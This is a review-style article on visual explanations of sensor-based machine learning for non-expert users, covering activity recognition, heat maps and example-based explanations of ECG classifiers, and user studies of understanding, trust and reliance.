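# Visual explanations of sensor-based machine learning for non-expert users: methods and evidence

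## What a sensor model reports and how understanding is measured

Visual explanations of sensor-based machine learning are pictures, charts and video clips that show people without technical training what a model has detected from sensor signals, or why it gave that result. The signals come from motion sensors in phones and watches, switches on doors, heart monitors, WiFi receivers and car cameras. The model turns them into a short report, such as "walking", "irregular heartbeat" or "making coffee", and a patient, relative or passenger has to decide whether to believe it. Few of these people can read the signal itself, so researchers give them something they can read, such as a coloured stretch of a heart trace, a video that GeXSe generates from a detected activity, or a display that shows passengers what their automated car has detected.

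Visual explanations of sensor models are part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models intelligible to people. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) define explaining as building a bridge between a model and a human, and they require it to be both accurate and easy to understand. A picture can easily meet only one of these requirements.

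### From signal to label

A sensor model is a machine-learning model that takes sensor signals as input and outputs what it detects in them. Many sensor models infer what a person is doing, a task called activity recognition. The usual sensors are an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, and a gyroscope, which measures rotation around them. For one widely used public data set, 30 people wore a phone at the waist while they walked, went up and down stairs, sat, stood and lay down. The phone recorded six channels 50 times a second, so the raw signal is six long columns of numbers.

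Software cuts these columns into time windows, short stretches that the model classifies one at a time. In this data set, each window lasts 2.56 seconds and holds 128 readings per channel, or 768 numbers in all. Short windows allow quick answers, but Jarrar, Cresson and Paroissin (2026) point out in *Signature-Based Feature Learning for Human Activity Recognition* that such windows can cut a movement in two. If a step begins in one window and ends in the next, the model has to classify each window from only part of the step.

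The model uses the 768 numbers to compute a score for every activity on its list. A typical model converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, say 0.71 for walking upstairs, 0.22 for walking on the level, 0.05 for walking downstairs and 0.02 for everything else. The app displays the most likely activity, "walking upstairs", and usually drops the rest. Google's *DetectedActivity*, a reference page for app developers, describes similar output from phone software. It lists types such as walking, running and riding in a vehicle, each with a confidence between 0 and 100. Google notes that the confidences for one moment need not add up to 100, because a person can be walking inside a moving bus.

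Some of the labels are wrong, and on the screen they look the same as the correct ones. The best model that Jarrar and colleagues built labelled 85.8% of the windows correctly, with only six activities to choose from. Other models do much better on other recordings. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition*, a review by Kundu, Chen and colleagues (2026), cites one with an accuracy of about 98.7% on its developers' own data.

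### What the model detected, and why

Anyone can check the label "dog" by looking at the photograph, but this does not work for acceleration data. The windows of data labelled "walking" and "walking upstairs" both appear as six jagged lines, while sitting and standing both give nearly flat lines. Kundu and colleagues describe a gap between low-level measurements and the meaning of an action, because sensor signals are noisy, correlate with one another, and relate only indirectly to the label.

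People can make some use of such plots if they already know what happened. Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven (2023), in *A Matter of Annotation*, had 11 people wear a smartwatch for two weeks and label their own activities. In the second week they also labelled a plot of their wrist acceleration in the evening, with a diary of the day as a memory aid. Their labels became more consistent, and models trained on those labels improved by up to 8%. But six of the 11 were researchers in signal processing, and the participants knew from the diary what they had been doing. Finding the start of a known badminton match on a plot is far easier than recognising badminton from the lines alone.

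A picture can help a user understand a model's output in two ways. It can show what the model detected, as a drawing of a person on a staircase does. It can also show why the model chose that label, which requires marking the part of the signal responsible, such as the half-second of movement that changed the label from "walking" to "walking upstairs". Suppose a woman gets an alert that her father has fallen. An animated figure lying on the floor makes the alert vivid. But if she suspects a false alarm, she needs to know which sensor responded and when, and the figure doesn't show this, although it looks as if it does.

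### Heat maps and how to compute them

The most common way to show why a model produced an output is a heat map, which colours the input to mark the parts that most affected that output. Three methods of computing heat maps recur in the literature.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, which slide many small pattern detectors along the signal. Each detector produces a feature map, a record of where its pattern occurred. For each map, Grad-CAM measures how much the score for the chosen label would change if the map's values changed slightly, and averages the results into one weight. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and keeps only the positive values. Because it uses these maps instead of the raw readings, Grad-CAM is better at marking a moment in time than at singling out one sensor channel.

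LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of a single window, for example by blanking out segments, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, with copies closer to the original counting for more and a penalty for using too many terms. The weights in the sum are the explanation, and they hold only for that window and ones very similar to it. Kundu and colleagues cite two studies in which the results varied from case to case because the sensor channels were correlated, as they generally are on a moving body.

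SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide a model's output among the parts of its input. Suppose a model gives "walking" a probability of 0.2 with no sensor data, 0.5 with the accelerometer alone, 0.4 with the gyroscope alone and 0.9 with both. The accelerometer adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.4. The gyroscope's share, calculated the same way, is 0.3. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. With 20 segments of signal there are more than a million combinations, so in practice software estimates the shares.

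Explanation by example does without colouring altogether and justifies an output by showing similar cases from the training data.

Any of these explanations can misrepresent the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the signal and the model's actual computation. A common test is to delete the parts that the heat map marks as important and run the model again. If the output hardly changes, the heat map marked the wrong parts. However, the result depends on how the parts are deleted, and Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that different versions of the test can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Even a perfectly faithful heat map of an acceleration signal can be hard for a non-expert to understand, because it shows only six jagged lines with some parts marked in red.

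### Pictures made by a generative model

The alternative is to make a new picture of the event instead of showing the signal. Many current image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to a large number of images, step by step, until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise at each stage. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time (denoising) until a picture emerges. The process is steered by a condition, which is extra information that the network receives at every step, such as the words "a person pouring coffee". Many of these models save a great deal of computing by working in a latent space, a compressed form in which a small grid of numbers represents a whole image. A decoder then turns the finished grid into pixels.

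The image model fills in details that the condition does not specify, based on its training images and chance. For example, a door switch and a motion sensor carry no information about the colour of a kitchen or the age of the person in it, but a generated picture will show the kitchen in some colour and the person with a face.

Kundu and colleagues describe such explanations formally. Let x be the sensor signal, y the sensor model's output and e the explanation. The generator learns a probability distribution, p(e | x, y), which gives the chance of each possible picture for that signal and output. The user sees one draw from this distribution, and a second draw for the same event may look different.

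If the designer gives the generator only the label y, the signal x drops out of that formula and p(e | x, y) = p(e | y). Two windows labelled "walking upstairs", one from a person on a staircase and one from a phone jolting about in a bag, then lead to the same kind of clip, equally sharp and equally convincing. If t is what really happened, then P(t | y, e) = P(t | y) for a viewer who has already read the label. The clip does not change the probability that the label is correct, because it adds no evidence from the signal. It can still be useful, for instance to someone who cannot read the label, or who will notice more readily from a picture that it does not match what they were doing. In the second case, the viewer recognises the error from their own knowledge of what they were doing.

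A picture must depend on x to serve as evidence, but that dependence is not enough to make it faithful to the model. A generator might take the rhythm of the steps from the signal while the sensor model chose its label based on something else, perhaps a quirk in how that phone sat on the belt. The clip would then match the signal but misrepresent why the model chose the label. Kundu and colleagues list the difficulty of verifying faithfulness among the main limitations of generative methods. It is easy, however, to test whether the picture depends on the signal by holding the label fixed, changing the signal and checking whether the picture changes to match.

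An experiment with text suggests that many users would not notice if an explanation told them nothing. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age at which to claim a US Social Security pension. After each practice case, one group read a real reason, for example that a person with a long life ahead should file late to get larger monthly payments. Another group read a sentence with no new information, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefit. A third group got no explanation. In a later test without help, the group that had read real reasons missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the group that had read empty sentences and 2.87 for the group that had read nothing. The difference between real reasons and no explanation was not statistically significant on this measure, though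 it was on the bonus money that people earned. Yet the two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI assistant. The study used no pictures, so the size of the effect may not carry over to visual explanations. Still, a video clip that only restates its label also gives the user no new information.

### Liking, understanding and trusting

Satisfaction of this kind is a preference rating, a participant's judgement of which explanation is better or more satisfying. Preference ratings are easy to collect and help designers choose between layouts, but they do not measure what participants have learned.

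Self-rated understanding, meaning a person's agreement with a statement such as "I understand how the system works", rises easily. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), participants received an AI system's advice on how to cook an egg. Their average agreement with a statement about understanding the egg-cooking machine was 3.12, close to neutral, without an explanation and 3.70 with one.

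Tested comprehension is understanding measured by questions or tasks that have right answers. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that recommend things to groups, measured it separately from self-rated understanding. Participants answered six scored questions, and rated two statements about their own understanding both before and after those questions. A good question targets a specific mistake. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which used a model that assesses credit applicants, asked whether a given factor was the most important one for all applicants. People who mistake the explanation of a single case for a general rule will answer incorrectly. Participants in that study rated their own understanding after the test. The order matters because Shymanski and colleagues cite earlier work in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding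 after taking a test.

Baer and colleagues measured both felt and actual understanding of heat maps over a signal. They showed 200 people curves with heat maps on them and asked whether an AI would put each curve in class A or class B. The highlighted stretch contained a peak for class A and a valley for class B. Participants had 20 practice rounds with the answers and then 20 test rounds without. The curves and the AI were simulated, so the researchers knew exactly where the highlight belonged and could shift it by a set amount. When the highlight was fully in place, people predicted 69.0% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When 85% of it was in place, they predicted 62.5% correctly, but the data did not settle whether accuracy had really dropped. At 70% and 55%, accuracy was 54.4% and 52.5%, only slightly better than guessing.

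Self-rated understanding fell much less. With perfect heat maps, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the two worst sets of heat maps, 40% and 37% still agreed, although nobody in those groups got more than 75% of the answers right. Averaged over the four groups, the correlation between each rating and the test score was at most 0.24.

Even with perfect heat maps, many people did poorly. Of the 51 who saw them, 23 got at least 80% right, while most of the others scored much closer to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule afterwards. Across the whole study, another 23 people described only the coloured areas when asked what pattern the AI used. These results come from an abstract task with no familiar activity behind the curves. Every participant had some kind of heat map, so the experiment cannot show whether a heat map is better than none. The results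 do make it very hard to accept self-ratings as a substitute for a test.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is what people do with its advice. Over-reliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. A user with calibrated trust avoids both.

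Attitude and behaviour are related to some degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people with higher trust scores followed an AI's advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. This correlation measures agreement with the advice, whether or not the advice was correct. Low trust could be useful, as one participant explained: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

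### One hundred alerts

Suppose a fall detector sends 100 alerts, 80 true and 20 false, and a relative either acts on or dismisses each one. The number of correct decisions is 80, minus the true alerts dismissed, plus the false alerts dismissed. The table gives invented figures for four versions of the system.

| What the relative sees | True alerts dismissed (of 80) | False alerts dismissed (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
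|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 8 | 2 | 74 |
| Label and a picture that inspires confidence | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Label and a picture that inspires doubt | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Label and a picture that exposes weak evidence | 4 | 12 | 88 |

With the label only, the relative dismisses a tenth of the true alerts and a tenth of the false ones, which is no better than dismissing alerts at random. The confident picture raises the relative's trust in all 100 alerts, so they accept every one, including the 20 false alarms. The number of correct decisions still rises from 74 to 80 because the detector is usually right. Both a questionnaire and a count of correct decisions would show this as a success. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 used the count of correct decisions.

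Only the last picture improves reliance, because it leads the relative to dismiss 60% of the false alerts but only 5% of the true ones. To improve reliance, an explanation has to widen the gap between the share of false alerts people reject and the share of true ones. Higher or lower trust across all 100 alerts does not show that the gap has widened. A clip that depends only on the label cannot widen it by itself, because all 100 alerts carry the label "fall", so the 20 false ones come with the same clips as the 80 true ones. To tell them apart, the relative needs other information, such as from a phone call they just had with the father.

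Counting all decisions equally is also a simplification. A relative who follows the last picture makes 12 fewer needless trips than one who acts on every alert, but misses 4 falls. If a missed fall is more than three times as bad as a needless trip, the relative would do better to ignore the picture and go every time. Studies therefore have to report both kinds of error. In the review, 13 experiments measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance.

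Asking people for a judgement before showing them the system's output, as 20 of the 22 experiments did, also helps show whether a picture changed anyone's mind. Without that first judgement, researchers can't distinguish a person who spotted the false alarm because of the picture from one who would have spotted it anyway. The results so far give little reason to expect much from the usual explanations. Raees and Papangelis list both highlighted features and similar examples among the measures with no effect on appropriate reliance. Making people think harder about the advice, or giving them a second opinion, did help.

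## Heartbeat recordings explained by highlights and by similar examples

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the small voltages that a beating heart produces at the skin. A normal beat appears as a low bump (the P wave), a sharp spike (the QRS complex) and a broader bump (the T wave). Doctors recognise many heart disorders by the shape, height and spacing of these features, and a sensor model can learn to do the same. Most other people don't know how to read an ECG.

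In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues asked people without machine-learning expertise which explanations of a model that classifies heartbeats they preferred. The model sorted heartbeats from the public MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Dataset into five classes. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 86.2%.

### Two ways to explain a heartbeat

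For the ECGs, the researchers used three kinds of heat map: SHAP, Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM that marks smaller areas) and saliency maps, which measure how much the model's output would change if each reading changed slightly. They scaled the voltage readings to between 0 and 1 and treated each ECG as an image one pixel high, with one reading per pixel. Each method scored points in this row, and software then plotted the trace and coloured the background behind each slice of time according to its score. The SHAP colours also showed whether a slice counted towards or against the label.

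For explanation by example, the team wrote a program called ExMatchina. It runs the new heartbeat through the model and records the activations at the last convolutional layer, which are numbers for how strongly the layer's pattern detectors responded. It does the same for the heartbeats in the training data, and looks for the training heartbeat whose list of activations, b, has the highest cosine similarity to the new list, a:

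cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

Suppose the layer produces only three numbers, with a = (3, 0, 4) for the new heartbeat and b = (4, 0, 3) for one from the training data. The top of the fraction is 12 + 0 + 12 = 24. Each square root is √25 = 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A training heartbeat with activations (0, 4, 3) would score only 12/25 = 0.48, so ExMatchina would show b instead. The overall size of the activations makes no difference, so a training heartbeat with activations (6, 0, 8) would score 1 because they have the same proportions as a.

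The user sees the training heartbeats closest to the new one, plotted in the same way and shown with their labels. These examples depend on the signal and the model's computation, unlike a video clip that depends only on the label. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested how closely such searches follow a model. When the researchers replaced the trained model with one that had random weights, cosine similarity at the last hidden layer picked out different examples, as it should. But that layer loses detail. When they merged a data set's original classes into two large ones and trained a model on those, the most similar example came from the same original class as the input only 63.6% of the time. If an ECG model has a single class for "abnormal", a patient could see an example of a different disorder from their own. ExMatchina uses a convolutional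 layer instead of the last hidden layer, so its figures may differ.

### What participants preferred

Jeyakumar and colleagues ran four surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The surveys covered photographs, tweets, spoken words and ECGs. Each question showed an input, the model's label and two explanations chosen at random, and participants picked the one they thought explained the label better. After removing people who answered too fast or failed too many check questions, the researchers had 4,970 responses from 455 participants.

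The table shows how often participants chose each method when it was one of the two options. A figure of 50% means they chose the method as often as the alternative. Anchor, which the ECG survey did not include, looks for parts of the input that are enough to determine the label.

| Explanation | Photographs | Text | Audio | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples (ExMatchina) | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
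| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Saliency maps | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |

The preference for examples on ECGs is far too large to be chance, given the margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. The result for text suggests a reason. LIME highlighted words in the tweet as positive or negative, and a reader can judge at once whether a highlighted word makes a tweet sound happy, while the most similar tweets sometimes seemed unrelated. A highlighted slice of an ECG means little to most people, but they can at least compare two similar traces.

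Jeyakumar and colleagues also suspect that heat maps lost because they sometimes marked things that people consider irrelevant, such as the flat parts of an ECG instead of the spikes. But the flat parts can be useful to a model. In atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, the P wave is missing, so some of the evidence lies where that small bump would normally appear. A participant who expects the spikes to matter would reject a heat map that accurately marked this area.

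### What the survey could not show

The NeurIPS conference accepted *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020) and published the paper's peer reviews. Several of the reviewers' criticisms concern what participants were judging. One reviewer asked whether the paper defined "better" anywhere. Two doubted that people without medical knowledge could judge explanations of an ECG at all.

For photographs, tweets and spoken words, the survey's check questions asked participants whether they agreed with the model's label, without telling them the true one. Jeyakumar and colleagues expected few people to be able to judge an ECG label this way, so for ECGs they supplied the true label and asked whether the model was right. Participants could answer by comparing the two labels, without looking at the trace. The question therefore removed careless participants but did not select people who could tell a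 normal heartbeat from an abnormal one.

The survey therefore measured which explanations people preferred, not whether explanations helped them detect errors. One reviewer described a design that would have come closer to testing this. Participants would see an explanation and guess whether the model's label is correct, and their accuracy would be compared with that of people who get no explanation. The same reviewer thought that ExMatchina might have had an unfair advantage. If a model recognises aeroplanes by the sky, a heat map reveals this by colouring the sky, but a similar photograph only shows another aeroplane.

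Other reviewers valued the survey as a first look at what users want from explanations, a question few researchers had asked. Jeyakumar and colleagues wrote that the results show which methods appeal to non-experts, but do not show that any method is inherently superior.

### Why a matching heartbeat can mislead

If the model mistakes an abnormal heartbeat for a normal one, it probably does so because the activations resemble those of normal heartbeats. ExMatchina searches by those same activations, so it will tend to find normal heartbeats that seem to confirm the wrong label. A cardiologist might spot the small difference that matters, but a patient is more likely to notice the overall resemblance, some of which has nothing to do with the diagnosis. For example, Jeyakumar and colleagues were impressed that the examples often matched the new recording even in its noise and in the position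 of the event within the window.

Experiments with handwritten digits show a small effect of this kind even when people can judge the match. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, showed 349 people digits that a model had labelled, some of them wrongly. One group saw the three most similar training images, such as zeros that looked like sixes next to a six that the model had labelled "0", while the other group saw unrelated digits. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw similar examples rated the wrong labels as slightly more correct (1.82 against 1.62 in one experiment, and 1.40 against 1.24 in the other), though they still recognised most of the errors. The examples made no difference to ratings of correct labels.

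In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 English speakers ordinary digits and digits in Kannada, a script from southern India, always with three similar examples. Participants identified 77% of the model's errors on ordinary digits but only 43% on Kannada ones. Yet they rated the examples for wrong Kannada labels 3.71 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.49 for wrong labels on ordinary digits. Because everyone saw examples, the study cannot show that the examples caused the missed errors, and Kannada digits are harder for people who don't read them. It does show that people can find examples helpful while missing most of the errors. Participants had also seen a printed version of every digit beforehand, so they were better prepared than people in the ECG survey.

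*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) tested explanations that included typical examples. When the model was wrong, participants tended to have more confidence in it the more explanation they got.

### The case for examples

Examples can also help people catch errors, depending on what is shown with them. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with the help of an AI system. Highlighted features increased over-reliance on the AI. Examples reduced it, and people who saw them did better with the AI than people or the AI did alone. These results are more encouraging than those in Raees and Papangelis's review, but the study was small, and 73% of participants either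 used machine learning often or claimed expertise in it.

For each of two similar cases, participants saw both the true answer and the AI's prediction. If the AI had been wrong about a similar case, they had a reason to doubt it on the new one. A heartbeat display could also show such errors: "The model also labelled this similar heartbeat normal, but it was abnormal." A patient can understand that warning without being able to read an ECG. The similar cases should come from recordings that the model did not train on, because many models get nearly all their training examples right, so those examples would seldom produce a warning.

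Hanawa and colleagues argue that the most similar example should have the same label as the model's output, since people may otherwise lose faith in a correct prediction. In their tests of cosine similarity at the last hidden layer, the labels matched 88.8% of the time. Designers may want to remove mismatches to make the output more convincing, but a mismatch may be the only sign of a problem that a layperson can read. Researchers could measure whether mismatches are common enough among wrong ECG labels, and rare enough among right ones, to be a useful warning before they show the display to anyone.

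Unlike heat maps, explanations by example show users other people's data. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that the displayed training cases could reveal personal information, and an ECG is part of someone's medical record.

### How reliable ECG heat maps are

The largest test here gives little support for the idea that heat maps identify the evidence accurately, which might have given designers a reason to use them even though people like them less. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods using 873,710 median-beat ECGs from 192,257 patients. A median beat is a single, cleaner heartbeat that software computes from a ten-second recording. The researchers trained ten models for each of nine diagnoses, each from a different random start. They used nearly all the ECGs for training and set aside 1,351 for testing, few enough to make the heat-map calculations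 feasible.

The methods often produced different maps for the same ECG and the same model. Maps from closely related methods had correlations of up to 0.96, but correlations between different families of methods were low. A single method also gave different maps for models trained on the same data for the same task. The average correlation between those maps was 0.52, ranging from 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, to 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the input. A doctor therefore cannot treat one map as a guide to what matters medically, although the maps are not necessarily wrong, since two equally accurate models may rely on different parts of the heartbeat.

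The researchers ran two further tests of faithfulness. In the first, they replaced a model's weights with random ones. Most of the maps then lost all resemblance to the originals, but saliency maps and the maps from SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation kept some. In the second, they altered the 30% of each ECG that a method had ranked as most important and measured the drop in the model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random ECG with the diagnosis above one without it. The AUROC started above 0.95, and guessing gives 0.5. Altering the parts that SmoothGrad ranked highest reduced it to about 0.50, so SmoothGrad had found parts that the model needed, despite its poor result in the first test. Altering those that Grad-CAM ranked highest reduced it only to 0.92. Grad-CAM++, a close relative of Grad-CAM, had narrowly been the most popular heat map for ECGs in the 2020 survey.

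Other studies report better results for Grad-CAM. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) ranked it best of 11 methods on measures that included how well the highlight falls on the expected part of the ECG. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* (2026) used Grad-CAM alongside another method, integrated gradients. Removing the 20% of the signal with the highest scores cut the model's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% when the scores were random. Heat maps can evidently work for some models and tasks, but developers have to check each combination.

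Even an accurate heat map does not show which property of the highlighted section mattered. Arends and colleagues point out that a coloured T wave could mean that its height, its shape or its distance from the spike was important. They cite a study in which clinicians rated the helpfulness of such maps at 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3.

### Later tests with clinicians

Most of the later ECG studies have asked people with medical training for their opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 12 cardiologists read reports based on SHAP, and 11 agreed that the reports increased their trust in the model's prediction. The survey did not test whether the cardiologists could tell right predictions from wrong ones.

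*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) addressed one weakness of ExMatchina, which looks for examples only after the model has chosen a label. The ProtoSSL model computes the label directly from the new ECG's similarity to stored training examples, so the examples it displays are part of the calculation. Seven fourth-year medical students rated its matches as more convincing than those from a model that had learned its examples from labelled data. However, the students saw only ECGs that the model had classified correctly, so the study did not test whether they would also be convinced by matches that supported a wrong diagnosis.

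## Heat maps on camera images, tested on non-experts

A photograph is a sensor reading that people can understand without training. If a model labels a picture "husky" and the heat map colours the snow behind the dog, anyone can recognise the snow and begin to doubt the model. In the ECG survey, where people preferred similar heartbeats to heat maps as explanations, participants had to interpret the trace as well as the colours. With photographs they only have to interpret the colours, so a poor test score is more likely to result from a problem with the explanation.

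Early tests with photographs still gave poor results. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested heat maps on image classifiers trained on pictures with captions printed on them. The researchers worked out whether each classifier relied more on the picture or the caption, then asked fifty people to judge this from heat maps. They were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that heat maps taught people some of the image features a network responds to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

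*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of such experiments, concludes that other kinds of explanation usually did better than heat maps. But people do use the information in heat maps. In one experiment in the review, maps unrelated to the AI made people worse at predicting its output than no explanation did, and real maps were more helpful than the unrelated ones.

### Choosing the best of three classifiers

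Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, tested whether people understand heat maps better after discussing them with a chatbot. They recruited 60 people from business, engineering, humanities and science departments, none of whom had been involved in research on explainable AI. Each participant saw explanations from one of four methods: Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients. Integrated gradients gradually turns a blank image into the photograph and adds up each pixel's effect on the output along the way.

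In the objective test, participants chose which of three image classifiers would do best on new photographs. The classifiers had accuracies of 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. Participants looked at five photographs whose labels all three classifiers agreed on, so only the explanations differed. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

Before any conversation, people who used Grad-CAM chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 47% for SHAP, 36% for LIME and 21% for integrated gradients. People's ratings of their own understanding did not reflect these differences. On a scale from 1 to 7, LIME users averaged 4.27 and Grad-CAM users 4.00.

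One third of the participants then talked with EMCEE, a chatbot that the researchers had built by training a general model, LLaVA-1.5, to answer questions about explanations. Another third talked with the original LLaVA-1.5, and the rest reread the material alone for 15 minutes. Everyone then repeated the test and the ratings. The table averages the published results over the four explanation methods.

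| Group | Correct choices, before → after | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Trust in the explanations (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 45% → 47% | 4.15 → 4.10 | 4.05 → 4.08 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% → 54% | 3.90 → 4.70 | 4.14 → 4.44 |
| EMCEE | 46% → 67% | 3.90 → 5.20 | 4.10 → 4.98 |

A conversation with EMCEE helped participants, while more time with the pictures made almost no difference. All three groups took the test twice and spent the session with explanations from the most accurate classifier, so practice and familiarity cannot explain EMCEE's advantage. Many participants lacked basic information. Of the 358 questions they asked the two chatbots, 87 were about general concepts, such as what a deep learning model is, and 168 were about the explanation on the screen. LLaVA-1.5 is from 2023 and is far weaker than today's models, so a current chatbot might help more.

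People's ratings of their own understanding rose along with their scores, but remained a poor measure of how well they actually understood. After talking with EMCEE, people with integrated gradients rated their understanding at 4.60 and chose correctly 44% of the time. Before the conversation, the Grad-CAM users in the same group had rated theirs lower, at 4.00, but chose correctly 80% of the time. Each of these figures comes from five people, so the exact values are unreliable.

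The test also made heat maps look more dependable than they are. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked photographs for which the better classifiers had the more sensible maps, meaning maps that marked distinctive parts of the object and left out the background. This was reasonable, because people can only show that they understand an explanation if it contains the answer. But participants could then succeed by simply choosing the map that looked most sensible, which can fail outside the experiment. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some methods produce maps that depend neither on the model nor on the data it learned from. They compare such maps to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without any model. An edge detector would draw a neat outline of a dog even if the classifier had learned nothing, so a map showing the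 same outline is not good evidence that the classifier recognised the dog, even if it looks convincing.

### Trust that rises without a test

Written explanations can also raise ratings of understanding and trust. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven explanation graphics with and without a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the graphics was a heat map on a photograph of a circuit board. With the text, average self-rated understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction being explained rose from 3.76 to 4.01. None of the questions had a right answer, so the study does not show whether participants understood more.

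The circuit-board text also included a result from an earlier study, in which heat maps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and on faultless boards) from 88.6% to 96.3%. Reading this could make participants trust the prediction more even if they hadn't looked at the heat map.

The inspectors' result is a strong point in favour of heat maps, but for a different use. An inspector already knows what a good board looks like and needs to know where to look. They can then check the marked component directly, without having to work out why the model marked it.

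When a model is flawed, people who understand its explanations better should trust it less. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), people who better understood charts explaining biased models tended to trust those models less, but the correlation was small (−0.28), and the explanations were SHAP, LIME and similar charts, not camera images. Zhang and colleagues measured trust in the explanation methods, not in the classifiers, so their study cannot show whether people learned to distrust the two weaker classifiers.

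### Heat maps next to a hand of cards

Skin photographs would make a harder test, because few people know which features of a mole are dangerous. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) used skin images and playing cards, but the skin images went to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. The 104 non-specialists, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack.

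Players saw pictures of the cards on the table and chose to take another card, stop or surrender. The right answer was the best move according to a published strategy guide, whether or not the player went on to win. An AI model suggested a move. It first detected a few named features, called concepts, such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and then worked out the move from these concepts alone. Players could therefore check the concepts against the cards they saw.

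Half of the players had a model that was right 98.9% of the time. The other half had one that was right 81.3% of the time, because the researchers had trained it on a deck with differently drawn aces and sevens. Within each half, one group saw only the suggested move, a second also saw the concepts, a third could correct the concepts with sliders, and a fourth had both the sliders and heat maps. Each person played one game without the AI and 14 with it. The table shows how often players chose the best move with the AI.

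| What players saw | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders, sliders not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts and sliders, sliders used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Concepts, sliders and heat maps, sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Concepts, sliders and heat maps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

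Heat maps brought no clear gain. With the accurate model, people with heat maps did slightly worse than people with no explanation and clearly worse than people who saw only the concepts. With the less accurate model, they did better than people with no explanation, but people who used the sliders without heat maps did about as well. The groups had about 13 people each, and players chose whether to use the sliders, so most of the differences between rows could be due to chance. The best-supported result is that a list of concepts improved play compared with no explanation (p = 0.042 in a one-tailed test). Players can easily check a listed total of 16 against the cards, whereas a coloured patch on a card does not show whether the model read it as a seven or an ace.

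Afterwards, players rated ten statements about the quality of the explanations. Furby and colleagues converted the answers into a score with a maximum of 1, and all eight groups scored between 0.71 and 0.78. The group with the accurate model and no explanation scored 0.74, the same as some groups that had concepts and sliders, even though its members had no explanation to rate. Furby and colleagues suggest that the scores were similar because each person saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with. The questionnaire did not distinguish between having an explanation and having none, so it is not a measure of understanding.

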